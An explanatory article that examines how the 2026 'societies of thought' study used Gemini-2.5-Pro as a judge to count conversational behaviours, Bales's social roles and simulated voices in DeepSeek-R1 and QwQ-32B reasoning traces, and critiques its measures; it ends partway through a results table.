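# How the 2026 "societies of thought" study detected simulated voices in reasoning traces

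## The study and the reasoning traces it examined

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes while it works on a problem, before it gives its final answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long traces. They do better than ordinary chat models on hard questions in mathematics, science and logic, and researchers disagree about why. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the traces of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and concluded that these models do better by simulating an exchange among several points of view inside a single trace.

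The five authors are Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai, Nino Scherrer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Evans, who work at Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute. All but Lai declare employment at Google, which also makes Gemini, the model used for most of the study's labelling.

### How reasoning models arise, and what the authors claim about them

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning turns it into a chat model that answers requests. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of text that earned high scores more likely. The score commonly depends on whether the final answer is right and the output has the correct format, not on the style of the reasoning trace. If objections and second thoughts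 become more frequent during this training, a natural guess is that they help, but they could also spread because they happen to accompany something else that helps.

Kim and colleagues think length alone cannot explain the improvement, although a model that writes more also computes more. Their alternative explanation is a "society of thought", which they define as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives". The perspectives take up conversational roles that set them in competition, which widens the range of ideas. In a multi-agent system, an engineer runs several models, or several copies of one, and passes messages between them. Kim and colleagues claim that DeepSeek-R1, a single model writing one stream of text, produces something that behaves like the record of such a conversation.

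The study's descriptive claim is that the traces contain more signs of conversation than the traces of ordinary models do. Its causal claim is that this conversation helps the model reach correct answers. Labelling finished traces can support the descriptive claim, but the causal claim needs experiments that change the model and then examine what it writes.

The idea that a reasoning trace might contain several voices comes from older theories of human thought. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *The Enigma of Reason* that human reasoning evolved mainly as a social process, through argument between people who disagree. The literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin described thought as an internalised conversation, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in *Society of Mind*, described intelligence as emerging from many interacting agents. These theories explain why someone would look for voices in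 a trace, but they aren't evidence that the voices are there.

The authors decline to choose between reading the trace as talk among a simulated group and reading it as a single computational mind simulating such talk. Evans was less reserved when he announced the work. The forum essay *A Closer Look at the "Societies of Thought" Paper* quotes his statement that the models "spontaneously generate internal debates among simulated agents".

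### Versions and publication record

Kim and colleagues posted the preprint on arXiv on 15 January 2026, and the listing still showed a single version five days later. The hosts of Comet's *Live Paper Reading*, an online session with Evans on 3 March, wrote in the session notice that the paper was under review at *Nature*, but they are the only source for this.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* has a page on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with an abstract but no track or decision. The paper is probably a workshop entry, because the page's web address lacks the word "poster", which appears in the addresses of the main-conference posters in *icml 2026*, Hugging Face's public table of that year's papers. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to cite the work as a main-conference paper.

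Google's research website has its own entry for the paper, with an abstract that differs from the preprint's. As of 12 August 2026, it still had "multi-agent interactions" where the preprint has "multi-agent-like interactions". Without "-like", a reader could think that several agents really exist. The entry also lists only three authors, Kim, Evans and Lai (2026), and gives the share of the accuracy advantage due to social behaviours as over 60%, compared with "more than 20%" in the preprint. It looks like the abstract of an earlier draft, so the preprint's wording and numbers are the ones to use.

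The authors provide their judging prompts and many of their training settings. The preprint's closing statements do not mention code or data, and there appears to be no public repository. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of the procedure on new traces but cannot recheck the original labels.

### The problems and the six models

The traces come from 8,262 problems, which the authors sampled from six existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions):

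| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| BigBench Hard | Short puzzles in logic, language and tracking objects | 4,436 |
| MATH (Hard) | Multi-step mathematics, from algebra to number theory | 1,145 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 1,015 |
| MUSR | Murder mysteries, placing objects, allocating people to teams | 710 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 524 |
| MMLU-Pro | Advanced knowledge across many subjects | 432 |

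More than half of the pool is BigBench Hard, which includes tasks that the study's automatic judge rated very easy, such as evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects. An average over all 8,262 problems therefore gives more weight to short puzzles than to the long scientific problems that supply the most striking examples. Some of the 1,015 GPQA questions must be repeats, because the benchmark's makers released its three sets nested inside one another. For analyses that depend on correct answers, the authors drop IFEval, where they found accuracy hard to evaluate, and keep 7,738 problems.

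Six models answered every problem once, producing 49,572 traces. Two are reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and QwQ-32B, with 32 billion. Four are instruction-tuned models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, and two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The prompts contained no worked examples. All six models ran at a temperature of 0.6, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. At 0.6, a model can write a different trace each time it is given the same problem, so each trace is one sample of what the model could write, and the comparisons rely on the number of problems for stability.

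DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT matter most among the ordinary models because each shares a base model with one of the reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT and QwQ-32B both descend from Qwen-2.5-32B. A difference between the traces of two paired models therefore cannot come from their size or from the text they learned in their first stage of training. It can come from anything the developers did afterwards, including the chat model's instruction tuning and the reasoning model's reinforcement learning. The Llama models have no reasoning partner in the study. They show whether size makes a difference among ordinary models.

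Ordinary models do not normally write a separate reasoning trace, so the authors had to ask for one. In the examples they print, they told DeepSeek-V3 to put its step-by-step reasoning between "think" tags and not to answer directly. This gives every model a marked block of text to label, but the blocks can be very different kinds of writing. Asked to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire," DeepSeek-V3 wrote a single paragraph, mostly in the past tense, reporting that it had considered synonyms, found "burning fire" redundant and chosen "hurled" and "flames". DeepSeek-R1 went back and forth over "cast", "threw", "hurled" and several kinds of fire before settling on the same two words.

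DeepSeek-V3's paragraph reads like a report written after the thinking was done, while DeepSeek-R1's text reads like thinking in progress. Reports contain fewer signs of conversation, so some of the gap between the two kinds of model may be a difference of genre. Matching the models by ancestry doesn't remove that difference.

### How the labelling works

Nearly 50,000 traces needed labelling, so the study used an automatic judge, a language model prompted to label or count things in a text. The judge was mainly Gemini-2.5-Pro. For each kind of behaviour, the prompt contains definitions, usually with example phrases, and the full trace. The judge returns whole numbers in a fixed format, with 0 for anything it does not find. The published prompts for labelling traces include neither the original problem nor the name of the model that wrote the trace. The judge is therefore not told which traces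 come from a reasoning model, though their length and style could easily reveal it.

Besides signs of conversation, the judge counts four cognitive behaviours, habits that earlier researchers had linked to accurate reasoning:

- Verification is checking a result against what the problem requires.
- Backtracking is abandoning one approach and returning to an earlier point to try another.
- Subgoal setting is breaking the problem into smaller intermediate goals.
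- Backward chaining is starting from the desired answer and working back towards the given facts.

Kim and colleagues took the prompt for these from a 2025 paper by Gandhi and colleagues. Most of the prompt's examples are about using arithmetic to reach a target number, so the judge has to generalize from them when a trace is about chemistry or a murder mystery.

The study's detection methods, with what each one produces, are as follows:

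| Looking for | Material | Tool that labels it | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational behaviours | Text of each trace | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Four counts per trace |
| Socio-emotional roles | Text of each trace | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Twelve counts, added up into four groups |
| Cognitive behaviours | Text of each trace | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Four counts per trace |
| Voices | Text of each trace | Gemini-2.5-Pro, plus a model that turns descriptions of expertise into vectors | Number of voices, and how much they differ in personality and expertise |
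| Internal features | Activity inside a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | A sparse autoencoder, with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite sorting the features | Number of personality and expertise features active, and how evenly |
| Change during training | Traces from a small model at every tenth training step | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Frequency of each behaviour, alongside accuracy |

The socio-emotional roles are twelve categories that Robert Bales published in 1950 for coding what people do in small groups. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which a person or another model can describe. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B is a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and is not one of the six models above. Interpretability researchers often use it as a stand-in for DeepSeek-R1. The training experiment chiefly used Qwen-2.5-3B, which is smaller still. Evidence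 from either model applies to DeepSeek-R1 only by analogy.

Five of the six methods rely on Gemini-2.5-Pro to interpret text, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if each used a different instrument. If the model tended to label a word like "wait" as dialogue, it would raise several of the numbers at once. The authors compared many of its labels with those of a human rater and a second model, GPT-5.2.

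Descriptions of the study often mention voices that question, challenge, correct and reconcile. The news site The Decoder, in *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"*, wrote of perspectives that "challenge and correct each other". These verbs do not match one for one the four conversational behaviours that the judge counts, which are question-answering, perspective shift, conflict of perspectives and reconciliation. Questioning counts as question-answering only if the trace also contains the answer. Challenging and correcting both fall under conflict of perspectives, which the prompt defines as disagreement, correction or tension. Reconciling has its own category. The remaining category, perspective shift, matches none of these verbs and requires only a move to a different approach, with or without disagreement.

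Correction also overlaps with the cognitive behaviours, such as backtracking. In the rewriting task, DeepSeek-R1 wrote, "But note: 'cast' can be less forceful than 'flung'. So let's use 'hurled'." The judge counted one perspective shift, one conflict of perspectives and one instance of backtracking in those two sentences.

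## Coding social roles with a scheme made for human groups

Kim and colleagues wrote their own definitions for the four conversational behaviours, but they borrowed the scheme for socio-emotional roles from Robert Bales, a Harvard sociologist who had built it for observing people in meetings. Researchers had used it on human groups long before language models existed, so it is a less arbitrary choice than a new list, although its categories describe people who can see and answer one another.

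### How Bales used the scheme on people

In the autumn of 1946, Bales began making up categories for remarks as he observed the weekly meetings of seven colleagues who were running a study at the Harvard Psychological Clinic. Over the next three years he revised the list eleven or twelve times. It had five categories at one point and more than eighty at another before he settled on twelve. He explained in *Interaction Process Analysis* (1950) that earlier researchers had mostly drawn up a special list for each study, which made groups hard to compare. He wanted a list that would work equally well for a committee, a family, or a therapist with a patient, and that researchers could in time use to learn how often each kind of act normally occurs.

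In Bales's laboratory, two trained observers sat behind one-way mirrors and listened to the group through a loudspeaker. They split the talk into the smallest meaningful units, which could be as short as "yes". For each unit, they wrote two numbers, one for the speaker and one for the person addressed, beside one of the twelve categories on a moving paper tape. They also coded nods, sighs and laughter. A red light flashed once a minute to remind them to look round the group for signs of tension.

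In *A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction*, which Kim and colleagues cite, Bales (1950) scored an invented budget meeting. A member who says "Has anybody gone over our expenditures to date?" is asking for orientation, Bales's word for facts and clarification. A member who thinks the group has spent heavily on secretarial help is giving an opinion. Another, who sighs and examines his fingernails, shows tension. A member who insults a colleague shows antagonism, and the laughter that follows is tension release.

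The article also has a tally of 22,970 acts, all of which Bales scored himself. They came from groups as different as nursery-school children, married couples and college faculty, and he did not know how typical they were. They still provide a rough human baseline:

| Group in the 2026 study | Bales's category | Share of acts in his human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Shows solidarity | 1.0% |
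| Positive | Shows tension release | 7.3% |
| Positive | Agrees | 12.2% |
| Giving | Gives suggestion | 5.2% |
| Giving | Gives opinion | 30.0% |
| Giving | Gives orientation | 21.2% |
| Asking | Asks for orientation | 5.4% |
| Asking | Asks for opinion | 3.5% |
| Asking | Asks for suggestion | 0.8% |
| Negative | Disagrees | 6.6% |
| Negative | Shows tension | 4.4% |
| Negative | Shows antagonism | 2.4% |

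### How the study gave the scheme to the judge

Kim and colleagues told Gemini-2.5-Pro that it was an expert in Bales's method and asked it to count instances of each of the twelve categories in a "chain-of-thought or group interaction transcript". They put the trace under the heading "Transcript", but called the same material a "text" in the prompt for conversational behaviours. Calling it a transcript could make the model more likely to find social acts in it, though the study has no comparison to test this.

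The prompt defines each category in one line, mostly in the words of Bales's chart. Bales's observers had about twenty pages of definitions and examples, as well as intensive training. Gemini may have picked up some of the manual from its training data, but the prompt leaves out Bales's rules for hard cases.

The judge returned twelve counts per trace, which Kim and colleagues added up into the four groups in the table. The groups come from Bales, who called them Questions, Attempted Answers, Positive Reactions and Negative Reactions. He regarded the first two as neutral work on the task and the last two as social and emotional. Kim and colleagues report good agreement between the judge and a human rater for the four groups, but not for the twelve roles inside them. A single role can raise a group's total, so it matters which role is responsible.

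### What the negative and positive counts contain

In the study's published averages, antagonism and solidarity are about 0.00 per trace in every model. Tension averages higher in the reasoning models, with 3.82 instances per trace in DeepSeek-R1 against 0.14 in DeepSeek-V3, and 9.65 in QwQ-32B against 0.03 in Qwen-2.5-32B-IT. These averages are not adjusted for length, and reasoning models write longer traces. But length alone would explain the QwQ-32B gap only if its traces were roughly 300 times as long as those of Qwen-2.5-32B-IT.

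The wording of the definition explains much of this. In Bales's chart, showing tension covers asking for help and withdrawing from the situation. The study's prompt includes both and adds "expresses uncertainty", which reasoning models do very often.

Bales classified ordinary uncertainty differently. His manual lists "I'm not sure of the exact date" as asking for orientation, because the speaker is indirectly requesting a fact, and it counts reasoning and calculating aloud as giving an opinion. He kept the tension category for clearly emotional doubt, along with nervousness, shame, frustration and boredom. Following the manual would therefore have put many expressions of doubt in the reasoning traces under asking or giving, and the negative group would have been smaller.

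Kim and colleagues print part of DeepSeek-R1's trace on a difficult chemistry problem, with separate counts for each segment. The counts total 13 instances of tension, 4 of disagreement and none of antagonism. One segment scored for tension begins "Upon second thought" and includes the suggestion that a compound's name "might be a misnomer". In Bales's human groups, by contrast, disagreement made up about half of the negative acts and tension a third. So when Kim and colleagues report more "negative emotional roles" in reasoning models, they are largely describing more voiced doubt, not hostility between the simulated voices.

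Even as a count of doubt, the measure is inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3's answer to the same chemistry problem contains about a dozen hedges, such as "likely", "possibly" and "unclear", yet the judge found no tension in it and scored twelve opinions instead. The judge may respond more to doubt that interrupts a line of thought than to doubt stated calmly in a report. The difference could also come from how the examples were divided, since DeepSeek-V3's answer is a single block and DeepSeek-R1's trace is split into dozens of short segments. One pair of examples can't show which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to treat 3.82 to 0.14 as the true ratio of uncertainty in the two models.

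Some of the tension labels fit Bales's manual. In a trace from the study's training experiment, a small model fails at an arithmetic puzzle several times and writes, "We are still not finding a solution." The judge scored this as tension, and Bales's manual lists signs of a failed effort under the same heading.

The few antagonism labels in the printed examples are mistakes. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge labeled five segments as antagonistic. Four of them do little more than propose a version of the sentence, such as "I hurled my hatred into the flames." The fifth segment's text is missing from the printed table, but the surrounding lines show that it was another version. The judge evidently treated the hatred in the sentence as the speaker's attitude. Antagonism averaged near zero, so such errors had little effect on the overall results.

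Solidarity is also near zero, so the positive group consists almost entirely of agreement and tension release. The judge marked only two positive acts in DeepSeek-R1's printed traces, both of them agreement: "Yes, that makes sense" and "I think that's acceptable." Both times, the model was accepting something it had just written.

### The Jaccard index and two odd rows

A conversation normally has both sides of an exchange, so Kim and colleagues also measured whether paired roles turn up in the same trace. They used the Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap between two sets:

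$$J = \frac{\text{traces containing both roles}}{\text{traces containing at least one of them}}$$

Suppose a model writes ten traces. Four contain a positive role and five contain a negative one, including two that contain both. Seven traces have at least one of the roles, so the index is 2/7, or about 0.29. An index of 1 would mean that every trace with one role also had the other.

The index does not measure how often each role appears or in what order. A trace with fifty doubts and one unrelated "yes" scores the same as one in which every objection gets a reply. Strictly, a higher index shows only that both roles appear somewhere in the trace, though Kim and colleagues describe it as evidence of more balanced, dialogue-like interaction.

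The index has a further problem with asking and giving, because almost every trace contains giving. Suppose all ten of the invented traces contain giving and three also contain asking. Three traces contain both roles and ten contain at least one, so the index is 0.3, which is just the share of traces that contain asking. When one role is nearly universal, the index adds almost no information beyond the frequency of the other.

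That makes two rows of the study's results look odd. The figures below are the differences between each reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart after length control, a statistical adjustment that compares traces as if they were equally long:

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Asking, on its own | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| Jaccard index, asking and giving | 0.222 | 0.284 |
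| Jaccard index, positive and negative | 0.189 | 0.200 |

The row for positive and negative roles repeats the figures for asking, which should appear in the row for asking and giving instead. For DeepSeek-R1, the confidence interval and the test statistic (27.47) also match. For QwQ-32B, the test statistics differ slightly, at 27.21 and 27.24.

The most likely explanation is that the two Jaccard rows were swapped. If someone had pasted the asking results into the wrong row, the QwQ-32B figures would also match exactly. Instead they differ very slightly, as one would expect if a handful of traces contained no giving. This is an inference from the numbers in the preprint of 15 January 2026, so anyone citing the two rows should check them against the latest version first.

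With a swap, both indices would still be higher in the reasoning models. The advantage for positive and negative roles would be larger than the preprint reports, at 0.222 and 0.284. The advantage for asking and giving would fall to 0.189 and 0.200, and would not add support for the finding that reasoning models ask more.

### Whether the scheme carries over to a single text

Kim and colleagues only briefly explain why a scheme for groups should suit the output of one model. Their reason is that the roles "together characterize interactive group activity", so a trace that simulates a group should contain them. By contrast, they call the traces of ordinary models one-sided monologues, which mostly give information and contain few requests for it or reactions to it.

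Bales's writings offer some support for applying the scheme to reasoning traces. He preferred live observation and thought that a written transcript lost content, but he expected transcripts to be adequate for many purposes. His observers had a symbol for acts that people directed at themselves. In a footnote to the article, he saw no great difficulty in treating a single personality as an interaction system, provided that the system consisted of interdependent acts and not of "persons".

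Later researchers tried the scheme on people who communicated only in writing. *Use of the Bales model for analysis of small group communications* examined computer conferences for patterns that Bales had found in face-to-face groups. Some patterns also appeared online, where the members who sent the most messages tended to receive the most. Others did not, and messages to the whole group were much rarer than in person. The scheme can therefore be informative without faces or voices, but the participants were still separate people, and each message had a known sender.

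Bales's observers wrote down who spoke to whom for every act. A reasoning trace has no such record, and the study's role counts include neither a speaker nor an addressee, so it is often unclear whether an act is social at all. While rewriting the sentence about hatred, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a version, wrote "Why?" and gave its reasons. The judge scored this as a request for orientation. In a meeting, someone making that request would want to know something, but here "Why?" only introduces the next two lines. The judge also counted the same passage as question-answering, so the role counts and the conversational counts partly measure the same words.

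The "giving suggestions" category has a similar weakness. The prompt gives "let us" as an example. In a meeting, those words propose something to other people, but someone writing alone in mathematics or science will also write "let us consider" by convention, without simulating a colleague.

The near-absence of antagonism and solidarity is informative because these roles most clearly need a second person, whose status the speaker lowers or raises. Both are uncommon among people too, but at the rates in Bales's tally a group would produce two or three antagonistic acts and one act of solidarity in every hundred. The printed part of DeepSeek-R1's chemistry trace has more than a hundred scored acts, and neither role appears in it. The roles that do appear are questions, statements, doubts and acceptances, all of which a person working alone on paper could also produce.

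Bales's manual lists talking to oneself under showing tension, as a sign that a member has lost contact with the group. This rule is sensible for a meeting but awkward for a reasoning trace, because the entire trace could count as talking to oneself.

There seems to be little published work that could help with such problems. Kim and colleagues cite only Bales's 1950 article for the scheme, and earlier studies that apply his categories to language model output are hard to find. Nobody appears to have established a normal profile of the twelve roles for a model, the kind of baseline that Bales collected his 22,970 acts to provide for people.

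## Dividing a trace into separate voices

Bales's observers could see who was speaking, but the role counts for a reasoning trace don't identify speakers. Kim and colleagues looked for speakers separately, by asking Gemini-2.5-Pro how many voices each trace contained, what each voice was like, and which parts of the text belonged to it. The idea of a "society" of thought depends heavily on this method, because a single voice can also ask questions, express doubt and change its mind.

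### The procedure

The judge worked through each trace in four steps:

1. It decided how many distinct voices the text contained.
2. It answered a ten-statement personality questionnaire, the BFI-10, as if it were each voice in turn.
3. It described each voice's expertise and "cognitive function" in a short line.
4. Using a second prompt, it marked where each turn began by copying the turn's first ten words exactly, and gave the number of the voice speaking.

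A program uses the copied words to find where each turn starts in the trace. It then assigns all the text up to the next turn to a single voice, and one voice can have many turns.

The BFI-10 is a short form of the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire that describes personality by five broad traits. It has two statements for each trait, one of which raises the score while the other lowers it:

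| Trait | Agreement raises the score | Agreement lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Is outgoing, sociable | Is reserved |
| Agreeableness | Is generally trusting | Tends to find fault with others |
| Conscientiousness | Does a thorough job | Tends to be lazy |
| Neuroticism | Gets nervous easily | Is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | Has an active imagination | Has few artistic interests |

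The judge chose one of five answers to each statement, from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly". Kim and colleagues converted the answers to numbers from 1 to 5, reversed the scores for the statements in the right-hand column, and averaged each pair. A voice therefore scores 1 for agreeableness only if the judge strongly disagrees that it is trusting and strongly agrees that it finds fault with others.

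### What the prompt treats as a new voice

The first prompt defines a voice as "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role within the text". It then lists signs that may indicate one:

- linking words and phrases, such as "however", "but", "alternatively", "wait", "let me check", "actually" and "on the other hand"
- moves between roles such as setting up the problem, calculating, checking, correcting errors and summarizing
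- changes in rhetorical purpose or approach
- corrections and reconsiderations
- moves from one subproblem to another
- domain knowledge
- personality traits

The judge must apply the definition consistently, "treating each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives".

This is a very broad definition. Suppose a student working alone on a right-angled triangle writes, "The sides are 3 and 4, so the perimeter is 7. Wait, there's a third side. It's 5, so the perimeter is 12. Check: 3 + 4 + 5 = 12." The prompt would allow this to be split into three voices, one that calculates, one that corrects and one that checks. Under a stricter definition, which might require two positions each defended against the other, there would be only one. Both definitions are reasonable, so a count of voices means little unless the definition is stated with it.

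The judge used the same prompt on the traces of all six models, so a difference in their voice counts reflects some difference in the texts, but it is hard to say what that difference is. Reasoning models often write "wait" and "but" and correct what they have just written. The prompt names all of these as signs of a voice, so some of these models' higher voice count follows from the definition. The last two signs on the list create a similar problem for the diversity measures, because a judge that separates voices partly by personality and knowledge will tend to find voices that differ in those ways.

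The list helps the judge notice that one voice has stopped, but it has no rule for deciding whether the next voice is new or an earlier one returning. The printed part of DeepSeek-R1's chemistry trace has 57 turns, which the judge sorted into five voices. Another reader could have agreed with every boundary and still sorted the turns into three or eight voices.

The second prompt includes an instruction to mark "moderator interjections" and "short time warnings" as separate turns, although reasoning traces have neither. Kim and colleagues probably wrote it for the human debates on which they tested the method. The instruction also covers "brief transitions", which traces do have, so it may have increased the number of turns, but the judge had already decided the number of voices by then.

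### Five voices in a chemistry problem

The chemistry problem asks how many distinct kinds of hydrogen atom there are in the product of a multi-step synthesis. The judge gave the five voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace these scores for extraversion (E), agreeableness (A), conscientiousness (C), neuroticism (N) and openness (O):

| Voice | What it does, according to the judge | E | A | C | N | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
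| Planner/Executor | Breaks the problem down and predicts each step | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Associative Expert | Recalls similar reactions | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Visualizer/Builder | Tries to construct and name the molecules, with difficulty | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Critical Verifier | Doubts earlier assumptions and looks for errors | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pragmatist/Strategist | Considers the answer options and decides under uncertainty | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |

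Each description names a job that anyone solving the problem would have to do, and the personality scores mostly follow from that job. A voice that looks for errors will "find fault with others", so it scores low on agreeableness, and a voice that struggles will seem nervous. Other scores have little basis in the text. The Critical Verifier's extraversion score of 1 means that the judge strongly agreed that it is reserved and strongly disagreed that it is sociable, but nothing in its remarks about ring structures shows how sociable it is.

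The wording of the trace also seems to have influenced which voice each turn was assigned to. In the printed part, eight of the Critical Verifier's 15 turns begin with "But", and no other voice has a turn that does. Most of the eight raise a difficulty, but one only repeats facts from the question: "But it's combined with two equivalents of the other diene, and with NaI..." The judge counted no disagreement, conflict or verification in that turn. The most likely reason it was assigned to the Critical Verifier is its opening word.

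The judge did not split the trace at every cue, though. One turn of the Associative Expert contains "but" six times and "Actually" once, and the judge left it whole. It also counted five conflicts of perspectives within that single voice's turn, the most in any turn of the printed part. A high count for "conflict of perspectives" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the voices conflict with one another, although the study also calls the voices "perspectives".

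### How personality diversity is calculated

For each trait, Kim and colleagues measured diversity as the standard deviation of the scores within a trace, that is, their typical distance from the average:

$$P_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_{ij}-\bar{v}_j\right)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of voices, $v_{ij}$ is the score of voice $i$ on trait $j$, and $\bar{v}_j$ is the average score on that trait.

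The five agreeableness scores in the chemistry trace are 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3, which average 3. Their differences from the average are 1, 1, 0, −2 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 6. Dividing by five gives 1.2, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 1.10. The neuroticism scores are 2, 1, 5, 2 and 1, which average 2.2 and have a standard deviation of about 1.47.

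The results for all five traits are:

| Trait | Diversity in the chemistry trace |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 1.47 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.11 |
| Agreeableness | 1.10 |
| Openness | 0.84 |
| Extraversion | 0.73 |

With so few voices, one extreme score can decide the result. Without the Visualizer/Builder, neuroticism diversity would fall from 1.47 to 0.50. The formula gives every voice the same weight, regardless of how much text it has. The Pragmatist/Strategist has only three of the 57 printed turns, but leaving it out would reduce conscientiousness diversity from 1.11 to 0.65.

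A trace with one voice has a diversity of zero by definition, since there is nothing for the voice to differ from. Diversity also tends to rise with the number of voices, even when the voices themselves are no more varied. If voices came at random from a pool with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected value of $P_j^2$ would be

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{N-1}{N}$$

That is half the pool's variance for two voices and four-fifths for five, so a fair comparison between models has to account for the number of voices.

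### Seven voices in a rewritten sentence

The judge found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's attempts to rewrite "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." Kim and colleagues describe two of them. A creative ideator, with the highest openness and extraversion, generates alternatives. A semantic fidelity checker, with low agreeableness and high neuroticism, objects when a version adds something new, as in "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original."

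The turns suggest what the other voices do. One takes the sentence apart and lists synonyms. Another keeps returning to the instruction and what it permits. A third comments on style, calling one version "too plain" and another less forceful than the original. A fourth proposes reversing the word order, and a fifth announces decisions several times.

These are recognizable activities, but the boundaries between the seven voices are loose, and some of the assignments are questionable. A turn introduced by "Let me choose" was assigned to the voice that generates alternatives rather than the one that makes decisions. "Wait, that's not a word" was assigned to the decision-making voice, although two other voices specialize in objections.

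The trace also shows a weakness in using ten words to mark a turn. Two turns begin with the same ten words, "Alternatively, we can use: 'I threw my hatred into the", before continuing with "fire" in one and "roaring fire" in the other. In the printed table, the second of these turns starts in the wrong place and repeats the previous eleven turns as one long speech by the voice that generates alternatives. Apparently the program searched for the ten words and stopped at the first match. As a result, the table attributes the words of four other voices to that one. The mistake doesn't affect the number of voices or their personality scores, which come from the first prompt.

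By accident, the judge therefore scored almost the same passage twice, once as eleven short turns and once as a single block with one extra sentence:

| Label | Total over eleven turns | Single block |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 2 | 2 |
| Perspective shift | 8 | 5 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 4 | 5 |
| Reconciliation | 3 | 3 |
| Shows tension | 1 | 1 |
| Verification | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking | 2 | 4 |

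Most of the conversational counts barely change. The count of tension doesn't change at all, so this passage gives no evidence that cutting DeepSeek-R1's traces into short segments raised their tension scores. The counts of perspective shifts and the two cognitive behaviours change more. One passage isn't enough to establish how much the cutting matters, but the same comparison would be easy to run on a few hundred traces.

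### One voice in DeepSeek-V3

The judge found one voice in each of the two DeepSeek-V3 traces that Kim and colleagues print. It gave the voice in the rewriting task the top score for both conscientiousness and openness. It described this voice as able to take a sentence apart, generate alternative phrasings, "critically evaluate redundancy" and write a revised version.

The judge divided much the same jobs among several voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace. The prompt lists moves between roles as signs of a new voice, so the judge could have found three voices here, one that generates, one that evaluates and one that decides. But the paragraph lacks the back-and-forth of DeepSeek-R1's trace, which often links one part to the next with "but" or "alternatively". The judge found seven voices in that trace and one here, and this seems to be due more to the way they are written than to any difference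 in the work done.

The judge nevertheless counted two perspective shifts, one conflict of perspectives and one reconciliation in the same single-voiced paragraph. Taken literally, the results of the two prompts contradict each other, because a text with only one perspective can't shift between perspectives. The conversational labels and the voice count are separate measurements, and a trace can score on one without scoring on the other.

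The description of DeepSeek-V3's one voice in the chemistry task is wrong. It credits the voice with "creative writing and linguistic analysis" and discusses synonyms and vivid imagery, none of which relates to hydrogen atoms. The text matches the description in the rewriting task word for word. The personality scores for the two traces differ, so someone appears to have copied the description into the wrong table while preparing the examples. If the error is only in the printed table, it doesn't affect the diversity results. Even if it is also in the data, it wouldn't change the result for this trace, because a single voice has zero diversity however it is described. The table is still not a reliable example of how the judge describes expertise.

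### How expertise diversity is calculated

Expertise has no numerical score, so Kim and colleagues compared the judge's written descriptions. They used EmbeddingGemma-300M, a small Google model that converts a piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position in space. Texts with similar meanings get nearby positions. Expertise diversity measures how far the descriptions in one trace lie from their average position:

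$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot\bar{e}}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar{e}\rVert}\right)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of voice $i$'s description and $\bar{e}$ is the average of all the voices' embeddings. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, so identical descriptions give a diversity of zero. As with personality, a single voice also gives zero.

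Suppose a trace has two voices whose embeddings have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Each embedding is at 45 degrees to their average. The cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.71, so each voice's cosine distance from the average is about 0.29, and the square root of that is about 0.54. Kim and colleagues call their measure the "mean cosine distance", which would be 0.29 here, but the formula they print includes the square root. The root changes the size of the gap between two traces but not which one is rated more diverse, so anyone repeating the analysis needs to know which version produced the published figures.

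The content of the descriptions matters more than the formula. A trace can score well on expertise diversity without drawing on more than one field. Kim and colleagues prompted the judge to describe expertise and cognitive function together, and in the chemistry trace it mostly wrote about function. All five voices are doing organic chemistry, but their descriptions differ because one is about planning, another about remembering and another about checking. The paper's own examples of expertise are a theoretical physicist and a software engineer, and it illustrates high diversity with a trace that combines physics, analytic reasoning, finance and creative writing.

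### The diversity results

Kim and colleagues compared each reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart. A positive number means that the reasoning model's voices are more varied:

| Diversity in | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.567 | 0.825 |
| Agreeableness | 0.297 | 0.490 |
| Openness | 0.110 | 0.268 |
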